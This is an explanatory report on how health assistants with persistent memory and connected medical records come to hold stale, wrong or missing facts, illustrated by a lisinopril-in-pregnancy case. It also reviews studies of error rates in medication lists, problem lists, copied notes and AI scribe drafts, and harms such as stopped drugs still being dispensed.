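# Stale, incomplete or wrong user records in health assistants with persistent memory

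## How health assistants store facts about a user, and how those facts go wrong

A health assistant is a chatbot or app that answers questions about symptoms, test results, diet and medicines. Current ones run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict text. An LLM on its own keeps nothing between conversations, so someone who mentions a penicillin allergy in March has to mention it again in May. To address this, developers have added assistant memory, meaning facts that the assistant saves from conversations and supplies to the model in later ones. They also let users link a connected record, which is data the assistant reads, with permission, from a healthcare provider, a wearable device or a health app. Provider data usually comes from the electronic health record (EHR), the digital chart that a hospital or practice keeps.

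In January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. By July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number at more than 300 million. Neither figure measures how many of those conversations drew on stored facts.

Memory saves users from repeating themselves and lets an assistant tailor its answers, but those answers can then depend on things the user has forgotten saying or never said. A stored fact is stale if it was true when the assistant saved it but no longer is. It is wrong if it was never true of the user, and misattributed if it is wrong because it belongs to someone else, as when a mother's heart medication is recorded as her daughter's. A fact is missing if it matters to the answer but the assistant never stored it, or stored it and did not recall it.

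### The path of a stored fact

A woman might tell a health assistant in January that she takes 10 mg of lisinopril, a common medicine for high blood pressure, every day. In June she might say that she is eight weeks pregnant, and in July ask for a morning pill schedule. Lisinopril can harm a fetus, but she has not mentioned it since January. Whether the July answer accounts for this risk depends on what happened to her two earlier statements after she made them.

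A fact enters memory when the user states it or when software copies it from a connected record, and all four faults can arise at this point. Users may misremember a dose, leave out the ibuprofen they buy without a prescription, or never link the clinic that prescribes half their medicines. A synced list can be out of date when it arrives. OpenAI warned at the July launch that a medicine may stay listed after the user stops taking it. People also ask questions on behalf of relatives. *MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of assistant memory motivated by experience with the Chinese company Ant Group's health assistant, counts such questions among the ordinary sources of noise in a memory store. Its example is a user who writes that "my father recently has high blood pressure".

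The next step is extraction, in which software, usually an LLM, picks out what seems worth keeping from the conversation and rewrites it as a short note. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, relied on strong cues such as an explicit request to remember something. A year later, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process that compiles information about the user from past chats without being asked. Both methods miss some facts, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users that memory does not retain every detail. Extraction can also turn true statements into false notes. "My doctor is thinking of putting me on lisinopril" can become "takes lisinopril", and the note about the father's blood pressure can leave out that it is the father's.

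Most stale facts arise while a note sits in storage. Nobody makes a mistake; the user's life changes and the note isn't updated. OpenAI acknowledges that its older saved memories "tend to go stale over time and eventually become incorrect or irrelevant". Stale facts are easier to catch if the note includes provenance, the recorded source and date of the fact. In July, "Takes lisinopril 10 mg daily, according to the user, 14 January" shows that the information is six months old and may need checking, which "takes lisinopril" alone does not. Background rewriting can bring a note up to date, but it can also merge two notes badly and corrupt or lose a correct fact.

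Retrieval selects which stored facts are given to the model with a question. OpenAI says ChatGPT searches a user's history only when that is likely to improve the answer. Many memory systems rank stored notes by how closely they resemble the question, which is a poor guide to medical importance. For example, "morning pill schedule" is closer in wording and topic to "takes lisinopril 10 mg daily" than to "eight weeks pregnant", so such a system could retrieve the medicine but not the pregnancy. The model would then answer without the pregnancy record, even though it is stored.

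Retrieval also gets harder as the store fills. Wang and colleagues report that missed retrieval and over-retrieval are both frequent in Ant Group's real deployments. As conversations accumulate, so do near-duplicates, and the system becomes prone to retrieving redundant or outdated fragments. They call this decline in performance as memory grows "memory saturation". It would affect medicine records too. If a patient's dose went from 5 to 10 to 20 mg, the store would hold three almost identical notes, and similarity to the question would give no reason to prefer the latest.

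The system then places the selected notes in the model's input, next to the question. A note can lose its date or the words "according to the user" in this step, and an undated note in the present tense reads as current. If the input has a length limit, some notes at the end are cut off. The model then writes the answer, and it can still overlook a fact in its input or treat an outdated one as current.

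If the July schedule lists lisinopril without a warning, the woman cannot tell from the answer alone which step failed. The assistant may never have saved the June statement as a memory, it may have failed to retrieve it, or the model may have had both facts in its input and failed to connect them. Each failure needs a different fix. ChatGPT shows a list of sources below some personalized answers, which helps, though OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor behind a response.

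### Health in ChatGPT

OpenAI's product is the best documented of the large consumer systems, and its design changed twice in 2026. In the January version, open to a small group of early users, Health had its own separate memories. Health conversations could use context from ordinary chats, such as a recent move, but ordinary chats could not use anything from Health. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, the help page for that version, says that Health could also draw on memories saved in the user's main account if the setting was on.

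The separation between Health and ordinary chats limited how far a wrong health fact could spread. It also left out relevant facts, since ChatGPT could not use a food allergy saved in Health when a user asked for a recipe in an ordinary chat. OpenAI found that early users held over 70% of their health conversations in ordinary chats, so on July 23 it launched a new version to US adults in which ChatGPT can use connected health data in any conversation. OpenAI's examples are choosing a restaurant around a dietary restriction and planning a family weekend around a recent injury. Both uses are helpful, but the suggestions will be wrong if the restriction has ended or the injury has healed.

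At launch, ChatGPT showed a permission prompt before using connected data, unless the user had chosen to always allow it. For connections made since September 14, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT by default uses the data when relevant without a prompt each time, except for sensitive actions. OpenAI said it made the change because more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to skip the prompts. The prompts didn't check whether the data were correct, but they did alert users, before the answer appeared, that ChatGPT was about to use stored data.

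By early November, OpenAI's help page for the new version, *Health in ChatGPT*, also described proactive updates, which ChatGPT may send when new medical records sync or a new trend appears in the user's Apple Health data. On November 19, OpenAI announced that it was extending Health to Android, the desktop app and dots (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*). Dots are always-on agents that work between conversations, and since late October some have been able to text their users unprompted. OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2 (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*), but Health is still limited to the United States.

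The accuracy of stored facts matters more when an assistant sends messages unprompted. A user who asks a question provides some current context, even if only through her phrasing, and reads the reply with a purpose in mind. An unprompted reminder relies on what the system has already stored. If the record still lists a medicine she stopped taking in May, the exchange won't reveal the error unless she objects.

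The facts are stored in three layers, which OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* (late November version) and the company's page on memory describe as follows.

| Layer | Where its facts come from | How a fact changes |
|---|---|---|
| Connected records | US provider portals, One Medical, Function Health, Apple Health, Android's Health Connect | At the next sync; ChatGPT cannot edit the source |
| Health profile (active conditions, current medications, family history) | Synced entries that the user reviews, plus what she adds | She edits the list, or asks ChatGPT in a chat to edit it |
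| Memories | Conversations, including those that use health data | Background updating, or the user's own correction or deletion |

ChatGPT does not make memories directly from synced data, but a conversation about that data can create one. If the woman asks in January what her lisinopril is for, ChatGPT may save a memory that she takes it, and that memory may remain after the clinic has updated its list. When a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything already in her chat history remains until she deletes those chats. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. If a user corrects her health profile in ChatGPT, the correction does not reach the clinic.

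The layers can therefore contradict each other. Suppose the woman stopped lisinopril on her own in May and marked it as no longer current in her profile. Nobody told the clinic, so its list, which synced again last night, still shows the medicine as active. The January memory still records her as taking 10 mg a day. Only the profile is right. If a hospital doctor then restarts the medicine in August and she doesn't update her profile, the connected record is right and the profile is stale. No fixed ranking of the layers gets both cases right, although the date of each entry would help.

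Neither the help page nor the July announcement states which layer prevails, and their hints conflict. OpenAI writes that profile updates "help ChatGPT understand your current context", which suggests that the profile should take precedence. The July announcement advises users to tell ChatGPT when something changes and to check important details against the original source. But if a patient stopped a medicine on her own, the original source is the outdated list. ChatGPT may well follow some internal rule, but users cannot predict from these two documents which version of their medicine list an answer will use.

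It is also unclear whether passing remarks update the profile. OpenAI's examples of changing the profile by chat are explicit requests, such as asking ChatGPT to update the current medications, and a confirmation appears when the update goes through. A user who mentions being eight weeks pregnant while asking about nausea has made no such request, so the remark might be saved as a memory without changing the list of active conditions. Information about other people can also cause errors. OpenAI says that the connected experience is for the user's own records, and advises people who look into a relative's health to use a separate account or a project with its own memory. Many people asking about a parent's prescription will presumably do neither.

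Anthropic's Claude reaches health data through connectors, which are links to outside services. According to the news article *AI Giants Vie for Healthcare Dollars*, it can read lab results and health records through HealthEx and Function, and wearable data from Apple Health and Health Connect. A connector passes on what the source holds, so an old medicine that the clinic never took off its list appears current. Ant Group's assistant, Ant Afu, depends heavily on what it accumulates about each person over time, so the main concern is errors in extracting and retrieving those facts. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at Ant Group, report problems at those steps. They say Ant Afu has tens of millions of active users and is used to manage chronic disease, follow up proactively and guide people on their medicines.

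### How different facts age

Some stored facts, such as blood group, don't need updating unless the user has a bone marrow transplant. Without a transplant, a wrong blood group was wrong when it was recorded, so the age of the entry won't reveal the error. Allergies can change, and most people with a true penicillin allergy lose it within about ten years, usually without finding out. Acting on an allergy the user no longer has means a second-choice antibiotic, but deleting one they still have can kill them.

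Diagnoses differ in how long they stay current. Type 1 diabetes is lifelong, but gestational diabetes, which appears during pregnancy, usually ends with the birth. It leaves a raised risk of type 2 diabetes, so it should stay in the record as a past condition. Weight usually changes slowly, so a figure from January is accurate enough for most questions in July, unless the user has been ill, become pregnant or started a weight-loss drug.

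Records of medicines are especially hard to keep current. A seven-day course of antibiotics has a known end, but a blood-pressure tablet is open-ended, and the patient can stop taking it without the change being recorded. Dose changes are worse in one respect. If the dose doubles, the drug's name is still correct and the entry looks familiar, so a user skimming her profile will probably miss the error.

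Pregnancy changes faster than anything else on the list, but it changes predictably. "Eight weeks pregnant" is out of date a week later. A system that stored the date of the statement can calculate the current week and when the pregnancy must be over, but not whether it ended early.

OpenAI illustrates its newer memory system with the note "You're going to Singapore in July", which becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Software can make this update by comparing the date in the note with today's, but a note such as "Takes lisinopril 10 mg daily" has no date to compare. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own score for long-term accuracy as 52.2% in 2025 and 75.1% in 2026, apparently on the test that OpenAI describes as using prompts where the passage of time changes the correct answer.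 That is a large gain, but about one answer in four is still wrong. OpenAI's examples are about travel and takeaway food, so the score is weak evidence of how well the system handles medicines, where changes often can't be predicted from a date.

### The lisinopril case

Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor. It lowers the mother's blood pressure by blocking the enzyme that produces angiotensin II, a hormone that narrows blood vessels. The drug also crosses the placenta, and a fetus needs angiotensin II to keep its kidneys filtering. From the second trimester, fetal urine makes up most of the amniotic fluid, so when the kidneys falter, the fluid runs low. The lungs then grow poorly, the skull and limbs can develop abnormally, and some of these babies die before or soon after birth. The evidence for harm in the first trimester is weaker, and researchers dispute it. Some studies found more malformations,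 while others attributed the excess to the mother's high blood pressure. The US label's boxed warning, the most serious kind, still calls for stopping the drug as soon as possible once a woman is known to be pregnant.

A month after the woman in the case said she was eight weeks pregnant, she is about twelve weeks pregnant, close to the start of the period when the harm is best established.

Her three messages are consistent with several situations. She may have told her doctor in June and switched to labetalol or nifedipine, which doctors commonly prescribe in pregnancy. She may have read the leaflet and stopped taking lisinopril on her own, leaving her high blood pressure untreated. She may still be taking it every morning because nobody has warned her. Or the pregnancy may have ended. A connected medical record would narrow the possibilities, but it wouldn't settle which is true. A prescription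 may be listed as active only because nobody has updated the list, and she may still be taking leftover tablets from a prescription that was cancelled.

Researchers call this an implicit conflict, in which a later statement invalidates an earlier fact without explicitly contradicting it. Here the conflict is also propagated, meaning that a change in one attribute (pregnancy) undermines a fact about another (her medicines). After the June message, the note "takes lisinopril" may still be true, but it is not a safe reason to keep the drug on the schedule or to assume that a doctor has dealt with it.

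This rules out the replies that would look most helpful. A schedule that lists lisinopril at 8 a.m. encourages her to keep taking it, or to restart it if she had stopped. If the schedule omits it without comment and she still takes it, she gets no warning and may continue out of habit. She may also read the omission as advice to stop and go without treatment, when high blood pressure in pregnancy has its own risks, including pre-eclampsia and stroke. A reply that mentions the lisinopril she "used to take" presents a guess as a fact.

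The assistant should first warn her that lisinopril can seriously harm a developing baby, then ask whether she is still taking it, in words that don't assume too much about how the pregnancy is going. If she is, it should urge her to call her prescriber or maternity clinic that day about stopping and replacing the drug, because waiting three weeks for a routine appointment would prolong the exposure. A clinician needs to help choose the replacement because the choice depends on why she takes lisinopril. Doctors prescribe it for heart failure and after heart attacks as well as for high blood pressure, and the January note contains only the drug's name and dose. The assistant can add her prenatal vitamin to the schedule in the meantime. If it turns out that she switched drugs in June, she only has to type one line to say so, and the assistant gets its first update on her blood-pressure medicine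 since January.

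## How often medical records are wrong: audits and patient reports

When a health assistant connects to a patient's medical chart, it takes in any mistakes the chart contains. Researchers were counting these mistakes long before charts were linked to chatbots. In some studies, pharmacists or nurses reviewed patients' medicines one by one. In others, researchers checked notes against orders and test results, or asked patients who had read their own notes whether anything was wrong. The share of patients or notes with at least one error ranges from 8% to more than 90%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what each study counted.

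### Medication lists

The most direct way to check a medication list is to ask the patient what they take. In *Evaluation of a Web-Based Medication Reconciliation Application Within a Primary Care Setting*, Gionfriddo, Hu and colleagues (2022) had pharmacists do this with 224 adults at six primary care clinics in one US health system. They counted a discrepancy when the patient no longer took a listed drug, took a drug missing from the list, or took a listed drug in a different dose, form or frequency. Of the 224 lists, 207 (about 92%) had at least one discrepancy. The interviews took place right after a clinic visit, and the clinics' routine is to review the list at every visit.

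Stale entries were the most common fault. Of the patients interviewed, 77% had stopped taking at least one drug that was still on their list, and 42% were taking something the list lacked. The interviews were part of a trial of software for correcting the lists. The software made no measurable difference, so these figures combine the clinics with and without it. The patients interviewed took 11 or 12 medicines on average, compared with about seven among all the clinics' patients, so their lists had more chances to be wrong.

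Bosch-Lenders, Stoffers and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancies in prescribed medications*, compared three medication lists for each of 751 Dutch patients aged 60 or over with at least five long-term prescriptions: one from a nurse's home visit, one from the GP's computer and one from the pharmacy's. Any difference in name, dose or frequency counted as a discrepancy, except that medicines taken as needed only had to match by name. The lists differed on at least one medicine for 71.9% of patients, and on 21.8% of all medicines. The data date from 2010 to 2012, but the Dutch system for sharing prescriptions between doctors and pharmacists is still in development, and the team sees little reason to expect a substantial improvement since.

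Drugs for daily use had a discrepancy rate of 14.8%, compared with 42.4% for drugs that patients took at their own discretion and 63.9% for skin treatments. Bosch-Lenders and colleagues suggest that patients gradually adjust such medicines to their needs without telling anyone. An assistant can therefore put more trust in a listed blood-pressure tablet than in a listed cream or inhaler. The comparison left out over-the-counter medicines, which 61% of these patients took.

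### Problem lists

The problem list in a patient's chart is a running list of diagnoses, and it can leave out a real condition or keep one that has resolved. It is hard to audit because clinicians disagree about what belongs on it. In *Healthcare provider attitudes towards the problem list in an electronic health record*, Holmes, Brown and colleagues (2012) gave short cases to clinicians at two Boston hospitals and asked, for example, whether a family history of breast cancer should go on the list. The clinicians disagreed, and the team found that existing policies gave them little guidance on what to add or delete.

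Some omissions may come from misunderstanding the software. Makam, Lanham and colleagues (*Use and satisfaction with key functions*, 2013) surveyed 146 primary care providers in Texas in 2011 and found that 60% wrongly believed that recording a diagnosis for a visit also added it to the problem list. About half (51%) thought problem lists were unreliable and inaccurate, yet 68% said they kept their own patients' lists up to date. These are opinions, so they don't give an error rate.

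The closest thing to a count comes from a Quebec study, *Assessing the accuracy of an inter-institutional automated patient-specific health problem list* (Poissant, Taylor and colleagues, 2010). The researchers automatically built problem lists for 22,248 patients and asked the patients' 121 family doctors to accept or reject each entry. The software drew on billing codes, the reasons doctors gave when prescribing, and drugs that treat only one condition, such as insulin for diabetes. Doctors assessed about 107,000 entries and rejected 28% as incorrect or resolved. This figure understates the problem because the system automatically accepted the reasons doctors gave for their own prescriptions. Excluding those entries, doctors rejected about 41%.

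A rejected entry could be wrong or stale, and the study did not separate the two. The pattern by disease suggests that both occurred. Doctors accepted nearly all the billing entries for osteoarthritis, which is permanent, but only 75% of those for bronchitis, which usually clears up. None of these three studies measured how many real conditions the lists left out. That would require searching the full chart, which might still lack a condition diagnosed at another hospital.

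### Records split between providers

A patient with several doctors usually has several charts, and a change in one may never reach the others. In *Medication-Related Problems in Liver Transplant Recipients in the Outpatient Setting*, Dutch researchers compared the hospital's medication list with what 64 transplant patients used and found discrepancies for 37 of them (57.8%). Most were drugs missing from the hospital's record, such as an inhaler that the patient's GP had started.

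Even linked record systems can hold different information about the same patient. At the time of the Swedish study *Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden*, new prescriptions passed from doctors' records to the national pharmacy register, but no information passed back. A doctor who changed a dose without issuing a new prescription left the old dose on the pharmacy's list. Poissant and colleagues cite a survey in which community physicians lacked clinical information at 13.6% of visits, and in more than half of those cases the information was held outside their own system.

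Connecting more providers to an assistant fills some of these gaps, but it also brings in more entries that nobody has checked. In the Quebec data, doctors rejected 27% of the entries they checked from their own billing and prescribing, and 55% of those from other physicians. Some of the 55% may have been true diagnoses that the family doctor thought had resolved or didn't know about. An assistant that pools records from several clinics receives all of these entries, with no family doctor to reject any of them.

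### What patients find in their notes

Patients can spot errors that nobody else is in a position to notice, such as a record of an operation they never had. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020), the largest survey of this kind, asked patients at three US health systems whether they had ever found a mistake in their visit notes, not counting typing errors. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year, 21.1% said yes, and 42.3% of those called the worst mistake somewhat or very serious.

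At two of the three systems, patients who had found a very serious mistake could describe it, and the team classified 356 of these descriptions. Of these, 27.5% involved diagnoses, 23.9% medical history, and 14.0% medicines or allergies. Another 6.5% involved notes about the wrong patient, which in an assistant would become misattributed facts. One note recorded a patient's ductal carcinoma in situ, an early and non-invasive form of breast cancer, as "disseminated cancer", and another doctor sent the patient condolences.

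Only 21.7% of the invited patients responded, and the team did not check their reports against the charts. Among patients who had read one note, 9.9% had found a mistake, compared with 27.0% of those who had read four or more. People who worked in health care found mistakes more often than people who didn't (30.9% against 19.4%), which suggests that many patients miss errors they don't know enough to recognise.

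Surveys elsewhere gave both lower and higher figures. In *Patients’ Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors*, Lear, Freise and colleagues (2022) found that 17.8% of 445 users of a British shared-record portal had noticed errors, though only 40.7% said they definitely understood what they saw there. *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* put the figure at 12.4% of 210 patients and cited an earlier study that found 7.7%. *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, a national survey in Sweden, found that 50.7% of mental health patients had seen an error in their record and 34.8% had seen an omission. Among Swedish patients in general care, 35% had seen an error, according to Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund (2026) in *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records*. Psychiatric notes contain more judgements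 that a patient may dispute, so some of the gap could reflect disagreement with the clinician rather than factual error.

Hagström and colleagues also read 1,655 comments that patients in the Uppsala region had attached to their notes for clinicians to see. In 35.7% of them, patients pointed out an inaccuracy or omission, or disagreed with the note. One patient wrote, "It's the left foot, not the right as it says in the note." The comments came from only 659 people, who presumably commented because they had something to add or correct, so the figure is not an error rate for Swedish records.

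### Copied text

Clinicians often start a new note by copying an old one, which saves time but carries old statements forward under a new date. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, measured duplicated text in 104 million notes on nearly two million patients at Penn Medicine, a US health system. Their program marked any ten-word sequence that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of all text was duplicated, and the share rose from 33.0% in notes written in 2015 to 54.2% in those written in 2020.

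Duplicated text can be correct. A true penicillin allergy should appear in every relevant note, and copying is one way clinicians keep it there. But copying can also make an error look better supported than it is. If five notes list a drug the patient has stopped, a human reader or a language model may take them for five separate observations when four are copies of the first.

In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) examined copied text in 173 notes that trainee doctors wrote in an Oregon intensive care unit in 2022. A reviewer compared the copied passages with orders, test results, imaging reports and the log of medicines given, and found 521 errors. At least one error appeared in 86% of the notes. Most were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan did not mention. Another 11% were outdated statements. One note, for example,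 still described doctors stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart, when they had already restarted it.

Outdated statements were more common in notes with more copied text and later in a patient's stay, although both correlations were weak. In the interview study *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, clinicians said they sometimes forgot to update copied text, especially when busy. The 86% figure should not be applied to ordinary clinics, because treatment in intensive care can change several times a day. A sentence copied from yesterday is therefore far more likely to be wrong there than in the notes of someone who sees a doctor twice a year.

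### AI scribes

AI scribes are a newer source of error. A scribe turns the recording or transcript of a consultation into a draft note, which the clinician is supposed to check and sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. The consultations were recordings of British GPs with actors as patients, simulated US clinic visits, and scenarios the team wrote.

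A language model searched every note for errors and proposed 13,678, of which 5,898 passed its own filter for importance. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then checked each of these against the transcript for reasons to reject it, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 randomly chosen findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

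The largest group of failures, with 111 findings from 33 consultations, concerned allergies and medicines. The search could find the same mistake more than once, so these findings represent about 47 distinct errors. One scribe halved the paracetamol dose the doctor had specified. Another replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible on the recording, but the note listed a definite aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin early in a suspected heart attack, and this entry could lead them to withhold it.

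The aspirin entry would have accurate provenance: a real consultation, the correct date and a note signed by a doctor. Some errors were misattributions, which also occur in assistant memory. According to the transcript, one patient's maternal grandmother had cancer, but the scribe recorded it as the mother's.

Several features of the census affect how far its rate applies elsewhere. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which might have supplied the names, sexes and dates that they sometimes invented. Without those two classes of error, the rate falls to 24.8%. The notes were also drafts, and the team did not test how many errors a clinician would have caught before signing. The team also did not put human doctors' notes through the same process. A scribe company's own comparison, which Fox and colleagues cite, found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes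 on the same visits. Fox and colleagues also have a commercial interest because they build tools for evaluating AI, but they used none of their own products here and released their full method.

### Why the rates differ

Fox and colleagues also tested the census's method by having the same model judge 1,295 of the candidate errors twice, using the same notes and transcripts but a different standard each time. When told to refute a candidate if that was at all defensible, the model upheld 9.3%. When told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing, it upheld 79.0%. The team argues that neither figure is the true rate.

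Studies with human reviewers face the same choice but usually don't measure its effect. *Medication Discrepancies and Regimen Complexity in Decompensated Cirrhosis*, which covered people with advanced liver disease, did separate serious discrepancies from the rest. It compared what patients said they took with what clinicians had documented and found discrepancies in 79.4% of the medicines. A panel of clinicians judged 30% of those discrepancies to carry a high risk of harm. The table shows how much the result can vary within a single study.

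| Study | Broader count | Narrower count |
|---|---|---|
| Bell and colleagues | 21.1% of note readers had found a mistake | 8.9% had found one they considered serious, 2.1% very serious |
| *Medication Discrepancies and Regimen Complexity in Decompensated Cirrhosis* | 79.4% of medicines had any discrepancy | 23.8% had a high-risk one |
| *Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden* | 78% of patients, counting prescriptions missing from the list | 66%, counting only prescriptions on the list |
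| Bosch-Lenders and colleagues | 71.9% of patients had at least one discrepancy | 21.8% of medicines had one |
| Fox and colleagues | 96.5% of sampled notes, under the lenient instruction | 27.8%, under the strict panel |

The Dutch figures differ only because one is per medicine and the other is per patient. The patients took eight prescribed medicines on average. If each medicine had an independent 21.8% chance of a discrepancy, 86% of patients would have at least one. The actual figure is lower, at 71.9%, partly because discrepancies cluster in some patients. Most medication lists can therefore contain an error even when most of their entries are right. The rate per medicine matters more to someone asking an assistant about one drug, and the rate per patient matters more to someone who wants a schedule for all their drugs.

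Patient reports and chart audits also detect different errors. A patient can report only what she has read, understood and recognised as wrong, which lowers the rate, and some of what she reports may be disagreement rather than error. An auditor can check every line, but only against evidence elsewhere in the chart. If a doctor records that a patient denied chest pain when she had complained of it, an audit of orders and test results will miss the error. The 21.1% in Bell's survey and the 86% in the Oregon intensive care unit therefore measure different things.

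### How many errors reach a decision

None of these studies followed a representative set of errors to see how often someone acted on them. Individual reports show that this does happen. One patient in Bell's survey found a tenfold dosing error in a note that another doctor was using for an infusion. But such reports cannot show what share of errors affects treatment, or how often a nurse or pharmacist catches an error first.

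Patients can also receive correct care when their notes are wrong. The Oregon audit identified many of the errors from the hospital's own log of orders and medicines given. The patient whose antibiotic was missing from the plan was still receiving it, and the nurse worked from the order. A health assistant that has synced only the note would have no record of the antibiotic unless the patient mentioned it.

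## What happens when clinicians and clinical software rely on a wrong record

A wrong entry in a chart harms a patient only if someone acts on it. In a clinic, the doctor who prescribes, the pharmacist who fills the prescription or the nurse who gives the drug could act on the mistake, but any of them might also catch it. Researchers have traced a few kinds of error from record to patient, and the best-studied are drugs that a pharmacy kept dispensing after a doctor stopped them, penicillin allergies that patients do not have, and diagnoses that nobody recorded in a form software can read.

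### Stopped drugs that pharmacies kept dispensing

When a US doctor writes an electronic prescription, the EHR sends it to separate software at the pharmacy. For years, most systems sent nothing when the doctor later stopped the drug. Adrienne Allen, a Massachusetts physician, found this out when a patient came back still taking a medicine that Allen had stopped. In an interview for ACP Internist's *‘Discontinued’ medications a problem when using EHRs* (2013), Allen pointed to the EHR's prompt for a reason when a doctor stops a drug, which "gives the impression that the information's going somewhere when in fact it's not".

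Allen and Thomas Sequist then measured the problem in one large group practice. HealthDay's *Pharmacies often still dispense meds despite discontinue order* reported that doctors there electronically discontinued 83,902 medicines for high blood pressure, clotting, diabetes or high cholesterol between November 2008 and October 2009. The practice's own pharmacies dispensed 1,218 of them (1.5%) again over the following year.

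According to Scientific American's *Pharmacies Dispense Meds Even after Docs Stop Prescription*, 34% of the improper dispensings the researchers screened were flagged as high risk. They reviewed the charts for 416 high-risk cases and found potential harm in 50, or 12%. Of these, 18 involved a clinical reaction, 17 an abnormal laboratory result, and 8 a patient taking two drugs of the same class, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*. Typical reactions were low blood pressure, a slow heart rate, lightheadedness and cough. Cough is a well-known side effect of lisinopril, and Allen described doctors looking for the cause of a patient's cough before learning that the patient was still taking lisinopril months after they had stopped the prescription.

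The 12% is a share of the dispensings that the researchers already considered risky. The 50 cases are about 4% of all 1,218 dispensings, or about one for every 1,700 drugs that doctors stopped. The true figure is probably higher, because the chart review covered only high-risk cases and the study excluded outside pharmacies, which filled about half of the practice's prescriptions.

Studies at other health systems found that discontinued drugs were dispensed at higher rates. *Evaluation of the frequency of dispensing electronically discontinued medications and associated outcomes* (Copi, Kelley and Fisher, 2018) reported a rate of 5%. *Pharmacy e-Prescription Dispensing Before and After CancelRx Implementation* (Pitts, Olson and colleagues, 2023) reported 8.0% at Johns Hopkins. The Hopkins study was not limited to the few drug classes that Allen and Sequist examined, and it counted any sale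 from one minute to six months after the doctor stopped the drug. That could include a patient who left the clinic and picked up a prescription that had already been filled.

In *CancelRx*, Chui, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied how stop orders got lost at the University of Wisconsin's health system. When a doctor stopped a drug, the EHR sent a message to a shared pool of medical assistants, who were supposed to phone or fax the pharmacy. No one person was responsible for this, and the assistants had almost no training in it. Pharmacists had little chance of working out for themselves that a drug had been stopped, because their software showed a patient's allergies and past medicines but no diagnoses or test results, and they had to log in to a different system to see the doctor's current list. The paper cites an earlier study in which stopped drugs accounted for 41% of the differences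 between clinic and pharmacy medication lists.

CancelRx is an electronic message that cancels a prescription at the pharmacy, a job assistants would otherwise do. It carries the original prescription's identification number, so the pharmacy's software can find that prescription and block further refills. If the software finds no match, pharmacy staff can search by hand, and if they also fail, the doctor's EHR receives a denial. CancelRx works only if both the clinic and the pharmacy have switched it on.

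In Wisconsin, the share of stop orders that took effect in the pharmacy's software within 72 hours rose from 34% to 93% after the switch. At Hopkins, sales of stopped drugs fell from 8.0% to 1.4%. Neither study had a control group, but both tracked weekly figures for about a year before and after the change, and the figures improved immediately, which makes coincidence unlikely. Both studies covered only pharmacies in the same health system as the clinics, so the results might be worse at an independent pharmacy with different software.

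*The impact of electronic communication of medication discontinuation (CancelRx) on medication safety* (Pitts, Yang and Woodroof, 2022) reports a pilot in which CancelRx messages ended sales of discontinued drugs but also cancelled some prescriptions by mistake. Surescripts, which runs a national e-prescribing network, handled 277.8 million CancelRx requests in 2025. CancelRx is therefore widely used, but without the total number of discontinued prescriptions, we can't tell how many are still missed.

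### Penicillin allergies that patients do not have

Roughly one in ten Americans has a penicillin allergy on record, but when allergists test these people, about nine in ten tolerate the drug. Some had a childhood rash from a virus while taking penicillin. Others reported nausea, which is a side effect and not an allergy, and some have lost an allergy they once had. The chart usually lists only "penicillin", so neither a doctor nor a prescribing program can tell these patients from those who would have a life-threatening reaction.

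When a record lists a penicillin allergy, doctors sensibly choose another antibiotic, but a large study of British general-practice records linked that choice to more infections (Blumenthal and colleagues, BMJ, 2018). The researchers followed 64,141 adults who had a penicillin allergy on record and 237,258 similar adults who did not, for an average of six years. After adjustment for other differences, those with the recorded allergy had a 69% higher risk of MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics, and a 26% higher risk of *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotic treatment. Doctors had given them more of the broader or harsher substitutes, which the researchers estimated accounted for about half of the extra MRSA and a third of the extra *C. difficile*.

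The absolute risk was small, with fewer than 1% of people with the label developing MRSA. The study was observational, and people who acquire allergy labels may differ from others in ways that the records don't capture. It also didn't test who was truly allergic. People with a real allergy have to accept the risks of the substitutes, so wrong labels account for only part of the excess risk, though probably most of it, given how many labels turn out to be wrong when tested.

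A doctor who avoids penicillin because of a wrong warning in the chart has followed the record correctly, and any resulting infection may come years later. Because no single prescription looks like a mistake, this kind of harm is almost invisible in incident reports. Researchers needed hundreds of thousands of records to find it.

### Diagnoses that software cannot see

Clinical decision support is software that uses a patient's record to give clinicians alerts, reminders or recommendations. Many of its rules depend on coded entries in the patient's problem list. If a doctor has written "diabetic" in a note but never added diabetes to the list, a rule of this kind that reminds clinicians to arrange eye screening for diabetics won't trigger for that patient.

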